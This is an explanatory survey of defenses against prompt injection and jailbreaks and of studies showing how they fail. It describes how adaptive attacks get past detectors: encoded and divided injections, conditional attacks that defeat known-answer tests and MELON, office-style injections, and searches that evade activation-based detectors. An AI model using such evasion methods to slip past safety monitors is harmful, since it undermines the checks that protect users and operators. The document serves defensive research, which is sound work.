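| Type of prompt | Number | ProtectAI v2 correct | New classifier correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encoded attacks | 300 | 100% | 18.2% |
| Divided attacks | 180 | 99.4% | 88.1% |
| Malicious instruction inside quoted text | 190 | 78.9% | 100% |
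| Malicious instruction after quoted text | 133 | 80.5% | 100% |
| Harmless instruction inside quoted text | 161 | 95.7% | 78.5% |

About nine tenths of the attacks the new classifier missed were encoded. It caught most divided attacks even though it had never trained on one, so the 75.5% mainly reflects encoded attacks, one of the three withheld types. The non-English category has only eight attacks and eight harmless prompts, too few to conclude much.

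ProtectAI v2's lead also depends on the large number of encoded attacks in the test. Without them, the new classifier would have been about 94% accurate and ProtectAI v2 about 92%. Each detector did best on the attack types that its developer had apparently included in its training data. Akhi used different documents and instructions for training and testing, but both sets came from the same synthetic design, which gave the new classifier an advantage on planted instructions.

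### What 24 more examples changed

Akhi then added 24 of the withheld attacks to the training data, 15 encoded and 9 divided. On a test with the remaining encoded and divided attacks and all the harmless prompts, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 96.5%. Adding more examples, up to 120, brought no further improvement. Changing the amount of other training data or the size of the model had no consistent effect.

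Akhi generated the encoded attacks from six introductory phrases and five encodings, and the divided ones from a similarly small set of parts, so the test could have been easy. To check, Akhi trained on examples that used only some of these parts and tested on attacks that used only the others. Accuracy still rose from 80.6% to 97.6%, so the classifier hadn't just memorized the templates.

The result so far suggests a cheap remedy for missing attack types. But none of the harmless training prompts contained encoded or divided text, so the classifier could also have learned to flag those forms regardless of what the text said. Akhi tested this with 200 new prompts in unfamiliar encodings and formats, half of them harmless:

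| Detector | Encoded attacks caught | Harmless encoded prompts passed | Divided attacks caught | Harmless divided prompts passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier | 23.3% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 76.7% |
| New classifier with 24 added examples | 96.0% | 9.3% | 100% | 35.3% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 98.0% | 12.0% | 100% | 88.0% |

With the 24 examples, the classifier caught nearly all the encoded attacks but also flagged nearly all the harmless encoded prompts, so its overall accuracy on encoded prompts fell from 57.7% to 52.7%. ProtectAI v2 caught all 300 encoded attacks but was 55% accurate on encoded prompts overall, so its perfect score on the attacks mostly reflects that it flags encoded text.

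An operator whose users never send encoded text might be happy with that. But a filter that counts characters per token could provide much the same protection with far less computation, and its designers would know they were blocking text for its form rather than its intent.

### Does wider training data solve the problem?

Akhi concludes that the variety of attacks in the training data matters more than the amount of data. These results could mean that developers can solve the problem by collecting more kinds of attack. They could also mean that the classifier learns only the surface form of each kind added and will still miss new ones.

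The encoded prompts support the second reading, and so does the fact that PIGuard became less accurate on NotInject after its developers added attacks in more formats. In both cases, the classifier caught more attacks partly by treating a wider range of text as suspicious. The divided prompts are better evidence for the first reading. ProtectAI v2 caught all 50 attacks in this form and passed 88% of the harmless prompts, so it did more than recognize the form. Its training data may have included harmless text with a similar structure, but outsiders can't check because part of that data is confidential.

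Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested the effect of training on harmless examples that match the attacks. They trained a simple filter, which weighs the words in a tool's output, on attacks from AgentDojo. It flagged 81% of harmless notices that had the same formatting as the attacks. After they added such notices to the training data, along with outputs from the same tasks without an injection, the filter flagged only 4% of new notices in that format.

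The improvement carried over only partly to other formats. Kale and Vishwanath measured this with a second detector, trained on the same data, that reads the protected model's internal activity. In applications included in its training data, it flagged 11% of harmless notices in the familiar format but 49% in two formats that had appeared there only in attacks.

The text filter also had trouble with a new application. It flagged only 38% of the attacks that succeeded against the agent when it used the threshold from its training applications, but 87% when the threshold was based on the new application's normal traffic. Much of the apparent failure to recognize unfamiliar attacks therefore came from a badly placed threshold, which an operator can correct without collecting any attacks.

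Changing the threshold can't help when a detector gives attacks and harmless documents similar scores, as ProtectAI v2 did in *Confidently Wrong*. Its AUC for harmlessly worded instructions in documents was 0.42, slightly worse than guessing. Qwen2.5-7B, which was only asked to judge whether each input contained an injection, had an AUC of 0.91, so the text contained enough information to find most of the attacks, and a larger model could use it without special training. But Qwen also missed 80.5% of the attacks at the threshold set on standalone prompts.

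Better training data can thus correct known shortcuts if developers add harmless examples in the same form as the attacks, but it can't cover forms that nobody has thought of. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found a similar limit across 18 datasets. Withholding a whole dataset from training lowered one classifier's AUC from 0.996 to 0.912. These results all come from static tests, whereas adaptive attacks can also search for forms missing from the training data.

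Even ordinary attacks written by people can differ enough from the training data to go undetected. Akhi tried the detectors on 60 injections from a public collection by deepset. The new classifier caught 22.2% of them and ProtectAI v2 caught 36.7%. Deepset's own detector, trained on another part of the same collection, caught 98.3% and flagged none of the 56 harmless prompts. On Akhi's dataset, it flagged 332 of the 418 harmless prompts.

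## Detectors that watch how a model reacts to the text, from 2024

Some detectors give the suspect text to a language model and check whether it changes the model's behavior or internal activity. They don't need to recognize an attack's wording, language, position or setting, as long as every attack affects the model in the way they measure.

### Known-answer detection

Known-answer detection gives a model a trivial task with one correct answer and checks whether the suspect text distracts the model from it. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *DataSentinel*, trace the idea to a 2022 post by Yohei Nakajima. It works as follows:

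1. The detector generates a random key, such as a string of seven letters.
2. It writes an instruction to repeat the key once and ignore the text that follows.
3. It adds the suspect text and sends everything to a test model, which can be different from the model it protects.
4. If the key is missing from the reply, the detector labels the text as an attack.

For example, an injection that asks for a translation should make the test model translate something instead of repeating the key. In symbols, if *g* is the test model and *s* is the instruction containing the key *k*, the detector flags a text *x* when

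*k* ∉ *g*(*s* + *x*)

The method assumes that an attack overrides the test task, so the model follows the attack and leaves out the key. It also assumes that the attack's instruction stays the same whatever else the prompt contains, and that the attacker doesn't know the test. Liu and colleagues relax this last assumption by letting their attacker know the test model and all of the test instruction except the key.

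With an ordinary test model, known-answer detection flagged between 1% and 10% of harmless texts, depending on the application's task. It also missed up to 21% of the attacks that one search program produced. The detector misses an attack when the test model resists the injection and still repeats the key, so a model that resists injections well makes a poor test model.

### Training the test model to obey injections

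DataSentinel therefore trains the test model to be easier to hijack. The training alternates between a simulated attacker and the defender:

1. A search program adjusts attack text so that the test model still repeats the key while the application's model carries out the attacker's task.
2. A training program adjusts the test model so that it loses the key after reading the attack text but still repeats it after harmless text.
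3. The two steps repeat with the updated test model, for three rounds in the main experiments.

This is a minimax problem, in which one side tries to minimize a quantity that the other tries to maximize. Let ℓ be the negative logarithm of the probability that the test model gives to the key. The defender minimizes

−ℓ(key after attack text) + *β* · ℓ(key after harmless text)

where *β* sets the balance between missed attacks and false alarms. If the test model gives the key a 90% probability after an attack, the first term is −0.11. If training lowers that probability to 1%, the term falls to −4.6, which is what the defender wants. The simulated attacker pushes the first term the other way.

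Liu and colleagues tested DataSentinel on seven language tasks, including spam detection and summarization, using each one as both the application's task and the attacker's. Against nine existing attacks, it missed at most 7% of the attack texts and flagged at most 1% of harmless ones.

Those harmless texts were film reviews, text messages, news sentences and similar material, which would rarely contain an instruction. Emails often contain instructions, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel may flag harmless ones, so its false positive rate in an email assistant could be much higher.

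### Attacks that contain no instruction

Liu and colleagues also tried three adaptive attacks, in which the attacker always wanted the model to perform sentiment analysis, which means judging whether a text is positive or negative. The strongest of the three used a search program. These are the false negative rates, the shares of attacks that each detector missed:

| Application's original task | Ordinary known-answer detection | DataSentinel |
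|---|---|---|
| Finding duplicate sentences | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| Correcting grammar | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Detecting hate speech | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Judging whether one sentence implies another | 0.27 | 0.00 |
| Sentiment analysis | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Detecting spam | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Summarizing | 0.39 | 0.04 |

DataSentinel's rate was 0.87 when the application was already doing sentiment analysis and at most 0.06 otherwise. In the sentiment analysis case, the attacker doesn't need to give the model a new task and can just alter the text so that the model answers the original question incorrectly, such as by calling a negative review positive. The altered text may contain no instruction, in which case the test model has no instruction to follow and repeats the key.

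Researchers call such altered inputs adversarial examples, and they are notoriously hard to detect. The two tasks matched in only one case in this experiment, but the same reasoning applies to any application that makes a judgment an attacker wants to influence. For example, a job applicant may only want a screening model to rate their résumé more highly.

### Attacks that depend on the surrounding prompt

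Most injections contain an instruction, but that instruction can have one effect during the test and another in the application. Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues (2025), in *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM*, identify this as a structural flaw in known-answer detection. The detector puts the key in the same prompt as the attacker's text, so the attacker can tell the test model to return the key without knowing what it is. If the model obeys, the detector labels the attack as harmless.

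There are thus two ways to miss an attack. Let *ε*₁ be the probability that the test model ignores the attack and follows the test instruction, and *ε*₂ the probability that it follows the attack. An ordinary attack escapes only in the first case, while a conditional attack escapes in both:

false negative rate = *ε*₁ + *ε*₂

If *ε*₁ is 0.02 and *ε*₂ is 0.95, the detector misses 2% of ordinary attacks and 97% of conditional ones. DataSentinel's training makes the test model more likely to follow instructions, which lowers *ε*₁ but raises *ε*₂.

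DataSentinel caught 53.5% of Choudhary and colleagues' attacks when the attacker's task was summarization, which had been used in its training, but only 1.3% to 12.7% for other tasks. The attacks also worked on the models the detector protected, with a success score of up to 89% after subtracting the attacks it caught.

Liu and colleagues had already tested one conditional wording, and DataSentinel caught every instance. But a different wording reversed the result, so their test had shown very little about whether the detector could handle conditional attacks.

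Choudhary and colleagues also argue that DataSentinel's training doesn't make the detector more robust, because the untrained test model missed only 4.5% to 11.7% of the same attacks. But the untrained model flagged 79% to 100% of harmless texts, because it usually failed to return the key whatever it read. Its low miss rate therefore isn't evidence that it recognized attacks. Training made the detector usable against ordinary attacks, but it fails against conditional ones.

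In these experiments, the attacker's text was the whole input. Choudhary and colleagues say this makes the attack stronger but easier to notice. The results therefore don't show how often the attack would work inside a long, genuine email.

Keeping the whole test instruction secret wouldn't remove the flaw, because repeating a key always differs from the application's real task, and an attack can depend on that difference. Training on conditional attacks would help only with wordings similar to the training examples. Choudhary and colleagues recommend dropping the requirement that the test model obey the suspect text, which would turn that model into an ordinary classifier.

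### Running an agent a second time

MELON uses the agent's own next action as the test. Zhu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *MELON*, start from the observation that a hijacked agent's next action depends mainly on what it has just read. In symbols, if *A* is the next action, *T* is the user's task, *H* is the agent's earlier actions and *O* is the tool outputs, a successful attack makes

P(*A* | *T*, *H*, *O*) ≈ P(*A* | *O*)

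To check for this, MELON runs the agent again without the user's task:

1. The agent reads a tool's output and proposes its next tool calls, such as sending an email.
2. A second run receives the same tool outputs with a substitute task, which is to summarize the content and carry out any instructions in it.
3. MELON saves every tool call that the second run proposes. It keeps calls from earlier steps because the second run may reach the attacker's task sooner than the original run.
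4. It compares the original run's calls with the saved ones and stops the agent before it acts if any pair is sufficiently similar.

If the user asked for a summary of an invoice and both runs propose the same bank transfer, the transfer probably came from the invoice. MELON compares the two runs because raising an alarm whenever the second run proposes a tool call would also stop agents that had ignored the injection.

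On AgentDojo with GPT-4o as the agent, MELON reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 16.06% to 0.24%, and that of the strongest from 51.03% to 0.95%. It also roughly doubled model calls and lowered the share of tasks the agent completed when there was no attack from 80.4% to 68.0%. A version of MELON that repeats the user's request after the tool output raised that share to 76.3%, with an average attack success rate of 0.32%.

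MELON stopped nine of the 97 harmless tasks, a false positive rate of 9.28%. In all nine, the user had asked the agent to carry out instructions from an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these are real security risks because nobody had checked the instructions. But the user had requested these actions, and MELON can't distinguish a requested action from a hijacked one when the instructions for both come from an outside source.

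### What MELON misses

Zhu and colleagues examined 66 successful attacks that MELON missed across three agent models. In 48 of them (72.73%), the attacker aimed to influence the agent's written reply, for example so that it would persuade the user to buy something expensive. MELON compares only tool calls, so it can't detect this kind of attack.

When MELON compared the replies as well as the tool calls, the strongest attack's success rate rose from 0.95% to 17.33%, because the two runs often word their replies differently even when they make the same malicious tool call. MELON's accuracy therefore depends on the assumption that an attack works through a tool.

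In another ten cases, the original run already had some of the information that the attacker's task required, while the second run made extra calls to get it, so the two runs' calls didn't match. In the remaining eight, the agent made up information or called a tool that didn't exist.

MELON's title calls the defense "provable" because of a version that uses several substitute tasks and averages the similarity scores. If an attack's expected similarity is *μ* and the alarm threshold is a lower value *θ*, the probability of missing it with *n* independent runs is at most

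exp(−2*n*(*μ* − *θ*)²)

With *μ* at 0.7, *θ* at 0.5 and 100 runs, this is about 0.03%. But the proof doesn't show that *μ* is above *θ* for every attack. If an attack keeps its expected similarity below the threshold, adding runs makes a miss more likely. A conditional attack could do this by affecting the agent only when the agent has the user's real task. Nasr and colleagues' adaptive attacks later got past both MELON and DataSentinel.

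### Measuring where the model's attention goes

MELON and known-answer detection need only a model's output, whereas Attention Tracker needs access to the model's internal calculations. Before a language model produces a token, components called attention heads assign weights to the earlier tokens, which determine how much information the model takes from each. Each head's weights add up to 1. In *Attention Tracker*, Hung, Ko and colleagues (2024) found that injections shift some heads' weight from the application's instruction to the planted one. They call this the distraction effect.

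To find these heads, they gave the model 30 random sentences, once as they were and once with a basic injection added. For each head, they measured how much attention the prompt's last token paid to the original instruction. They kept a head if

*μ*ₙ − 4*σ*ₙ > *μ*ₐ + 4*σ*ₐ

where *μ* is the average attention and *σ* is the standard deviation, a measure of how much it varies, with *n* for normal sentences and *a* for attacks. Suppose a head gives the instruction 60% of its attention on normal sentences and 20% on attacks, with standard deviations of 4 and 5 percentage points. The comparison is between 44% and 40%, so the head qualifies. For a new input, the detector averages the attention over all the selected heads and raises an alarm if the result is too low.

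The check adds almost no computation because the model calculates these weights anyway. On two collections of short prompts, Attention Tracker improved AUC by up to 10% over earlier detectors. Hung and colleagues concluded that the same heads work across datasets and types of attack.

That conclusion didn't hold for agents. Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, tested the method on 51 examples from AgentDojo and found that it did little better than guessing with most of the five models they tried. They attribute this to long, structured tool outputs. A 2,000-token bank record that contains no instructions can draw attention away from a 20-token request, so low attention to the request is no longer a sign of attack.

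Kawasaki and Lee replaced the simple average with a classifier that uses every head and gives more weight to those that best separate attacks from harmless text. This improved detection in agent tests, but a classifier trained on other datasets still did poorly on AgentDojo. It needed examples from the application where it would be used, which removes much of its advantage over a classifier that reads text.

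### Linear probes and the trace of a jailbreak

Other detectors read a model's activations, the lists of numbers it computes for each token at each layer. The simplest is a linear probe, which multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results and converts the total into a probability:

*p* = σ(**w** · **z** + *b*)

Here **z** is the list of activations, **w** is the list of weights, *b* is a constant, and σ converts the total to a probability. Suppose **z** has two entries, 2 and −1, with weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and *b* is −1. The total is 3 − 0.5 − 1 = 1.5, which gives a probability of 82%. Developers train the weights on labeled examples, as they do for a text classifier, and leave the model unchanged.

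In *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (February 2026), Kadali and Papalexakis used such probes on eight open models. They compressed each prompt's activations to 20 numbers and trained a separate probe for each layer. The probes separated jailbreaks from harmless prompts in all eight models, often from the early layers onward.

They then used the probes to disrupt jailbreaks in a version of Llama 3.1 without its safety training. Whenever a layer's probe gave a jailbreak probability above 70%, the system skipped that layer. This blocked 78 of 100 jailbreaks and preserved normal answers to 94 of 100 harmless prompts. Kadali and Papalexakis counted jailbreaks that got incoherent or cut-off replies as blocked, and the 78 also includes any that would have failed anyway.

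The trace they found may be specific to one style of jailbreak. Their training and test prompts were mainly role-play and explicit orders to ignore safety rules, and the jailbreaks in both sets came from the same collection. They did not test attacks made by search programs. Results from Kale and Vishwanath's detector, which also reads activations, had already shown that this kind of detector can learn a prompt's format instead of its intent.

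### Four detectors under adaptive attack

In June 2026, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, tested whether such traces survive when an attacker tries to hide them. They gave the attacker full access to the model and the detector, and used a search program that tried to jailbreak the model and avoid detection at the same time. They set each detector to flag about 5% of ordinary harmless prompts. These are the shares of attacks that four existing detectors caught:

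| Detector | What it examines | Ordinary attacks | Adaptive attacks, Llama 2 | Adaptive attacks, Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HiddenDetect | Similarity to activations linked to refusals | 83% | 4% | 0% |
| SaP | Whether activations stay inside a learned safe region | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GradSafe | How changes to the model's parameters would affect its reply | 71% | 12% | 0% |
| HSF | The last layer's activations, using a small classifier | 38% | 28% | 0% |

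Even while evading the detector, the adaptive attacks still jailbroke the models 57% to 92% of the time. A layer's activations contain thousands of numbers, and each detector checks only certain patterns in them, so the search program has many ways to get past the detector and still elicit a forbidden answer.

Zhang and colleagues also tested harmless prompts that look malicious, such as a shop owner asking which shoplifting methods to watch for. They write that false positives rose sharply on such prompts for most detectors. HSF flagged 32% of them and GradSafe 9%, but HiddenDetect flagged only 6% and SaP 3%, slightly below SaP's rate on ordinary prompts.

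Adding look-alike prompts to the training data reduced false alarms but also made the detectors miss more attacks. SaP's false positive rate on look-alikes fell from 3% to 1%, while its detection rate for ordinary attacks fell from 73% to 41%.

### Following a prompt through every layer

Zhang and colleagues' own detector, Manifold Trajectory Kinetics or MTK, compares a prompt with known examples at every layer:

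1. The defender collects 800 harmless and 800 malicious prompts, none of them jailbreaks, and records the activations of each prompt's last token at every layer.
2. For a new prompt, MTK ranks all 1,600 examples at each layer by how close their activations are to the new prompt's. It finds the ten nearest harmless examples and averages their ranks.
3. This gives one number per layer. An anomaly detector trained only on harmless prompts flags the sequence if it looks unusual.

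If the ten closest examples are all harmless, their average rank is 5.5. If the 40 closest examples are malicious and the next ten are harmless, the average rank of those ten is 45.5.

MTK relies on jailbreaks following a different path through the model's layers than harmless prompts do. Zhang and colleagues expect a jailbreak to resemble a malicious request in some layers and then move closer to harmless prompts as the model becomes likely to answer. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might stay close to harmless prompts in every layer.

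Against ten existing attacks on four models, MTK had an average AUC of 0.94 and beat seven other defenses in 31 of 40 comparisons. It also caught 76% of the adaptive attacks on Llama 2 and 85% of those on Vicuna. But ranks don't change smoothly as the prompt changes, so the search program couldn't target MTK directly and used three substitute measures instead, such as distance from the harmless examples. The attacks on the other four detectors targeted the quantities those detectors measured, so the comparison somewhat favors MTK.

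Zhang and colleagues estimate that 17% of the adaptive attempts on Llama 2 both jailbroke the model and escaped detection. They multiplied the 72% jailbreak rate by the 24% miss rate, which is correct only if jailbreaking the model and escaping detection are unrelated. If every missed attack also jailbroke the model, the share would be 24%. Their estimate for another test setting was slightly higher, at 19%, but the main comparison uses 17%.

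MTK flagged 2% of the harmless look-alikes and caught 95% of ordinary attacks. Its 800 harmless examples included 200 look-alikes from the same benchmark as the test prompts, so the false positive rate could be higher on look-alikes from other sources.

Its detection rate also depends heavily on how many false alarms an operator will accept. In a separate test with ordinary machine-made attacks, the detection rates were:

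| False positive rate | HSF | HiddenDetect | MTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 12% | 3% | 19% |
| 1% | 19% | 52% | 74% |
| 5% | 31% | 83% | 93% |

If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, MTK's 5% setting produces about 54 false alarms for every attack it catches. The 0.1% setting reduces that to about five, but misses 81% of attacks that did not try to avoid detection.

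## The 2025 test of twelve defenses and the responses to it

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) examined ten methods for spotting images altered to fool a classifier. Each method relied on a property that was supposed to separate altered images from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner adapted their attack to each detector, and all ten failed. One detector had caught 98.5% of ordinary attacks on pictures of handwritten digits. An attack designed against it succeeded every time and changed the pictures only about 10% more than the ordinary attacks had. The detectors failed because they relied on properties of the attacks researchers had used until then, which other altered images didn't need to share.

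In October 2025, a team including Nasr, Carlini and others from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind released a similar test of twelve defenses for language models. The papers introducing most of these defenses had reported attack success rates near zero.

### The defenses and the attackers

The twelve defenses belong to four families:

| Family | Defenses | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Add markers, reminders or optimized instructions to the prompt |
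| Training | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | Train the protected model on example attacks |
| Filtering | ProtectAI v2, Prompt Guard 2, PIGuard, Model Armor | Run a separate detector |
| Secret knowledge | DataSentinel, MELON | Check how a model reacts to the text in a test hidden from the attacker |

Model Armor is a commercial Google product. The training defenses change the protected model, so they aren't input defenses, but like detectors, they can depend on the shape of their example attacks.

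Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of search. One adjusted tokens using the model's internal calculations, one trained a language model by rewarding it for successful attacks, and one had a language model repeatedly revise its most promising attempts. In the fourth, more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand in a contest with 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. For each defense, the team picked the methods that seemed most likely to work. When attacking a filter, the automated search received the filter's verdict and confidence score after every attempt.

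### How the defenses did

Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching had let through as few as 1% of the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, but adaptive attacks succeeded against them more than 95% of the time. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign rose from 2% to 96%. Adaptive attacks succeeded in every case against StruQ and Circuit Breakers.

The results for the four filters depended on the model they protected. The table gives figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller GPT-5 Mini. "Fixed attack" is the standard injection that comes with AgentDojo, and the second column shows how often the agent finished its task without an attack.

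| Filter | Tasks completed, Gemini | Fixed attack, Gemini | Adaptive attack, Gemini | Adaptive attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |

PIGuard held up best, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks with it as without it. Nasr and colleagues doubt that its remaining robustness would persist at a false positive rate users would accept. Liu's earlier test somewhat supports that doubt, because PIGuard missed nearly all of AgentDojo's ordinary attacks when its threshold allowed only 1% false positives.

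The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a filter. A static test with that attack would therefore have given a perfect score to any defense for this model, including one that did nothing. The adaptive attack succeeded 75% of the time with no filter.

The defenses that relied on secret tests failed because the tests weren't secret enough or because attackers could succeed without knowing them. Against DataSentinel, the attacker redirected the model to another task with more than 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense. MELON assumes that a hijacked agent will make the same tool calls when it runs again without the user's task. On Llama 3.3 70B, a search that used no information about MELON still succeeded 76% of the time, because it happened to find attacks that worked only in the original run. The rate rose to 95% when the attacker knew MELON's design.

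### Attacks that look like office text

Many of the successful inputs read like ordinary business text, such as a note about company procedure. They were not obviously harmful and did not openly try to override the user's instructions. A detector trained to recognize familiar attack wording would find little to flag in such a note, and one strict enough to flag it would also flag a lot of genuine office mail.

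A detector that receives only the note has no information about who wrote it or what the user asked for, so the problem goes beyond a gap in the training data. More examples of polite attacks could train it to flag polite instructions, but many of those are legitimate. Nasr and colleagues' attacks also got past several detectors used together. Detectors that all receive the same note without its context are likely to miss the same attacks.

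### What the test leaves open

The team gave attackers a large computing budget because it wanted to know whether each defense could be broken at all, not how much computation that would take. Some attacks needed fairly little. On Gemini, the median successful search took 13 attempts with no filter, 21 with Prompt Guard 2 and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out failed searches, so they understate the effort needed against the stronger filters.

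Few real attackers would see a detector's confidence score, but the contest shows that they may not need it. Participants could watch what the agent did without knowing whether a defense was present, and they still beat every challenge. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the automated search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favors the people, since hundreds of them could try each scenario and the search had one run. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

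The contest also measured the share of submissions that succeeded. With MELON, this share fell on five of six model configurations, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. With Prompt Guard 2, it rose on five of six, perhaps because participants had learned from the undefended version. Each comparison used a single pair of tasks, so the results are weak evidence about either defense. But MELON's figures suggest that a defense can fail against determined attackers and still stop most individual attempts.

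The attack success rates aren't a fair way to rank the twelve defenses, because Nasr and colleagues followed each defense's original evaluation where they could, so the tasks, models and definitions of success differ. The four filters share a benchmark, but the team had to drop some tasks for ProtectAI v2. That may explain why the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini is higher with ProtectAI v2 than with no filter.

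### Attackers that learn from refusals

*Adaptive Adversaries* (Jain, Hartmann and Li, 2026) measured how much an attacker gains from seeing the target's replies. In this benchmark, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked one another and themselves in 21 scenarios, such as getting a reviewer to accept a paper by appealing to false authority. The 945 contests lasted up to 15 rounds each, and only the attacker remembered the earlier rounds.

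| Defender | Successful in round 1 | Successful within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The success rates were still rising when the contests ended. An earlier abstract on the conference's website, also by Jain and colleagues, gives slightly higher figures, from 8.3% to 19.0%.

An attacker who learns nothing between attempts is still more likely to succeed with 15 attempts than with one. If each attempt against Gemini had an independent 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 15 would succeed is about 14% (1 − 0.99¹⁵). The benchmark therefore includes a separate control on three scenarios. With 15 attempts each, attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, and attackers who couldn't won none. The sample is small, but the difference is too large to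 attribute to chance.

In another control, letting the defender remember earlier rounds reduced the attacker's success rate from 57.4% to 31.5%. A gateway detector that scores each input separately lacks this advantage. The model would lose it too if the attacker could open a new session for each attempt.

Jain and colleagues also saved successful attack sequences and replayed them. The sequences worked again in 67.2% of trials on the model they were made for, but in only 11.8% of trials on the other two models. Testing a model with attacks gathered from another can therefore make it look much safer than it would be against an attacker who adapts to it. The defending models had no separate detectors and no working tools, so the benchmark measures their own resistance.

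### Keeping detectors as a cheap layer

By the 2025 test, defenders already had several ways to rely less on recognizing an attack's form. The most modest was to keep detectors but expect less of them. Nasr and colleagues call them a "useful—but limited" component, because detectors are easy to install and can stop some unsophisticated attacks.

The case for this is strongest where attackers reuse old material, as they mostly did on the web pages that Khodayari and colleagues examined. A detector can also force an attacker to make more attempts, which gives an operator more chances to notice the attack.

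But even this modest benefit isn't guaranteed. On Gemini, Prompt Guard 2 and Model Armor barely reduced the success of the fixed attack, while ProtectAI v2 halved it but also cut completed tasks almost in half. GPT-5 Mini resisted the fixed attack by itself, so a filter had nothing to improve. A lightweight filter therefore helps most when the model is weak against common attacks and the filter rarely flags the application's normal traffic. Relying on one also means assuming that most attackers won't adapt and that an attack that gets through can't do too much damage.

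### Defining forbidden content

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers define what a model must not reveal, whatever form the request takes. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, introduced them to protect against jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They work as follows:

1. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of forbidden and permitted kinds of content. Buying restricted chemicals is on the forbidden side, for example, and explaining high-school chemistry is on the permitted side.
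2. A language model writes requests and answers for each category. Other programs translate them, paraphrase them and recast them in the style of known jailbreaks.
3. Anthropic trains one classifier on the inputs and another on the outputs, along with many harmless examples.
4. The output classifier scores the answer after every token and stops the model as soon as the score is too high.

The output classifier makes this approach less dependent on the attack's shape, because the answer must contain the dangerous information to be useful, however the attacker disguises the request.

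Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to prevent universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every forbidden question in a field. Someone without expertise would need reliable answers to many questions, so a jailbreak that works on only one is less dangerous. They invited 405 people to attack a prototype, with rewards of up to $15,000. After more than 3,000 hours of attempts, no one had obtained answers to all ten test questions that were even half as detailed as an unprotected model's.

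That prototype also refused far too many harmless requests. A later version raised refusals on real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. It blocked more than 95% of jailbreaks in an automated held-out test, compared with 14% for the model alone. The best evidence of strength therefore comes from the prototype, not from the version with the low refusal rate.

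### The 2026 successor

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that the first design also made assumptions about attack shape. The input classifier missed harmful requests that were scattered through a longer harmless text. The output classifier missed answers whose meaning was clear only to someone who had also read the question. These disguises also made the model less capable. On difficult science questions, one such attack lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy from 74.2% to 32.3%, and another lowered it to 49%. The difference between the two results worried the researchers because it suggested that attackers could find disguises that reduced accuracy less.

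Their solution was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question. It was more robust than the old pair but took 50% more computation to run. To reduce this, the final system first checks every exchange with a linear probe, which reads activations that the protected model has already computed. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the system uses both scores to decide whether to stop the answer.

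The table compares the versions. A high-risk jailbreak is one that got the model to answer more than five of eight test questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Computing cost (old system = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks per million attempts | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
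| Two-stage system without a probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

According to Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the final system adds only about 1% to the cost of running the model. The drop in cost is the clearest improvement. Refusals fell less than the original paper's 0.38% would suggest, because the old design's refusal rate was only 0.073% in this comparison.

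The last gain in robustness is also uncertain. Attackers spent about 1,700 hours making 198,000 attempts on the final system and found one high-risk jailbreak. At the rate measured for the two-stage system without a probe, they would have found about 1.7 in that many attempts, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

No attack got the final system to answer all eight questions in half the detail an unprotected model gives. No paid participant managed this against the version without a probe either, but experts outside the program found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and a lot of effort. The contest had not measured what the strongest attackers could do, the same problem Nasr and colleagues found in tests with weak automated attacks.

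Constitutional Classifiers still depend on a developer being able to describe the forbidden content in advance and on the classifier recognizing it in the exchange. This approach suits weapons information much better than prompt injection. An attacker may inject an instruction to send an ordinary email that contains nothing forbidden. The email is harmful because of who receives it or because the user never asked for it.

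### CaMeL

Another response lets attack text reach a model but limits what it can make the agent do. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, is the best-known example. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe how it works:

1. A planning model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the tools, but no outside text. It writes a short program that carries out the request.
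2. The program runs and stores the tools' outputs as variables. The planning model never sees their contents.
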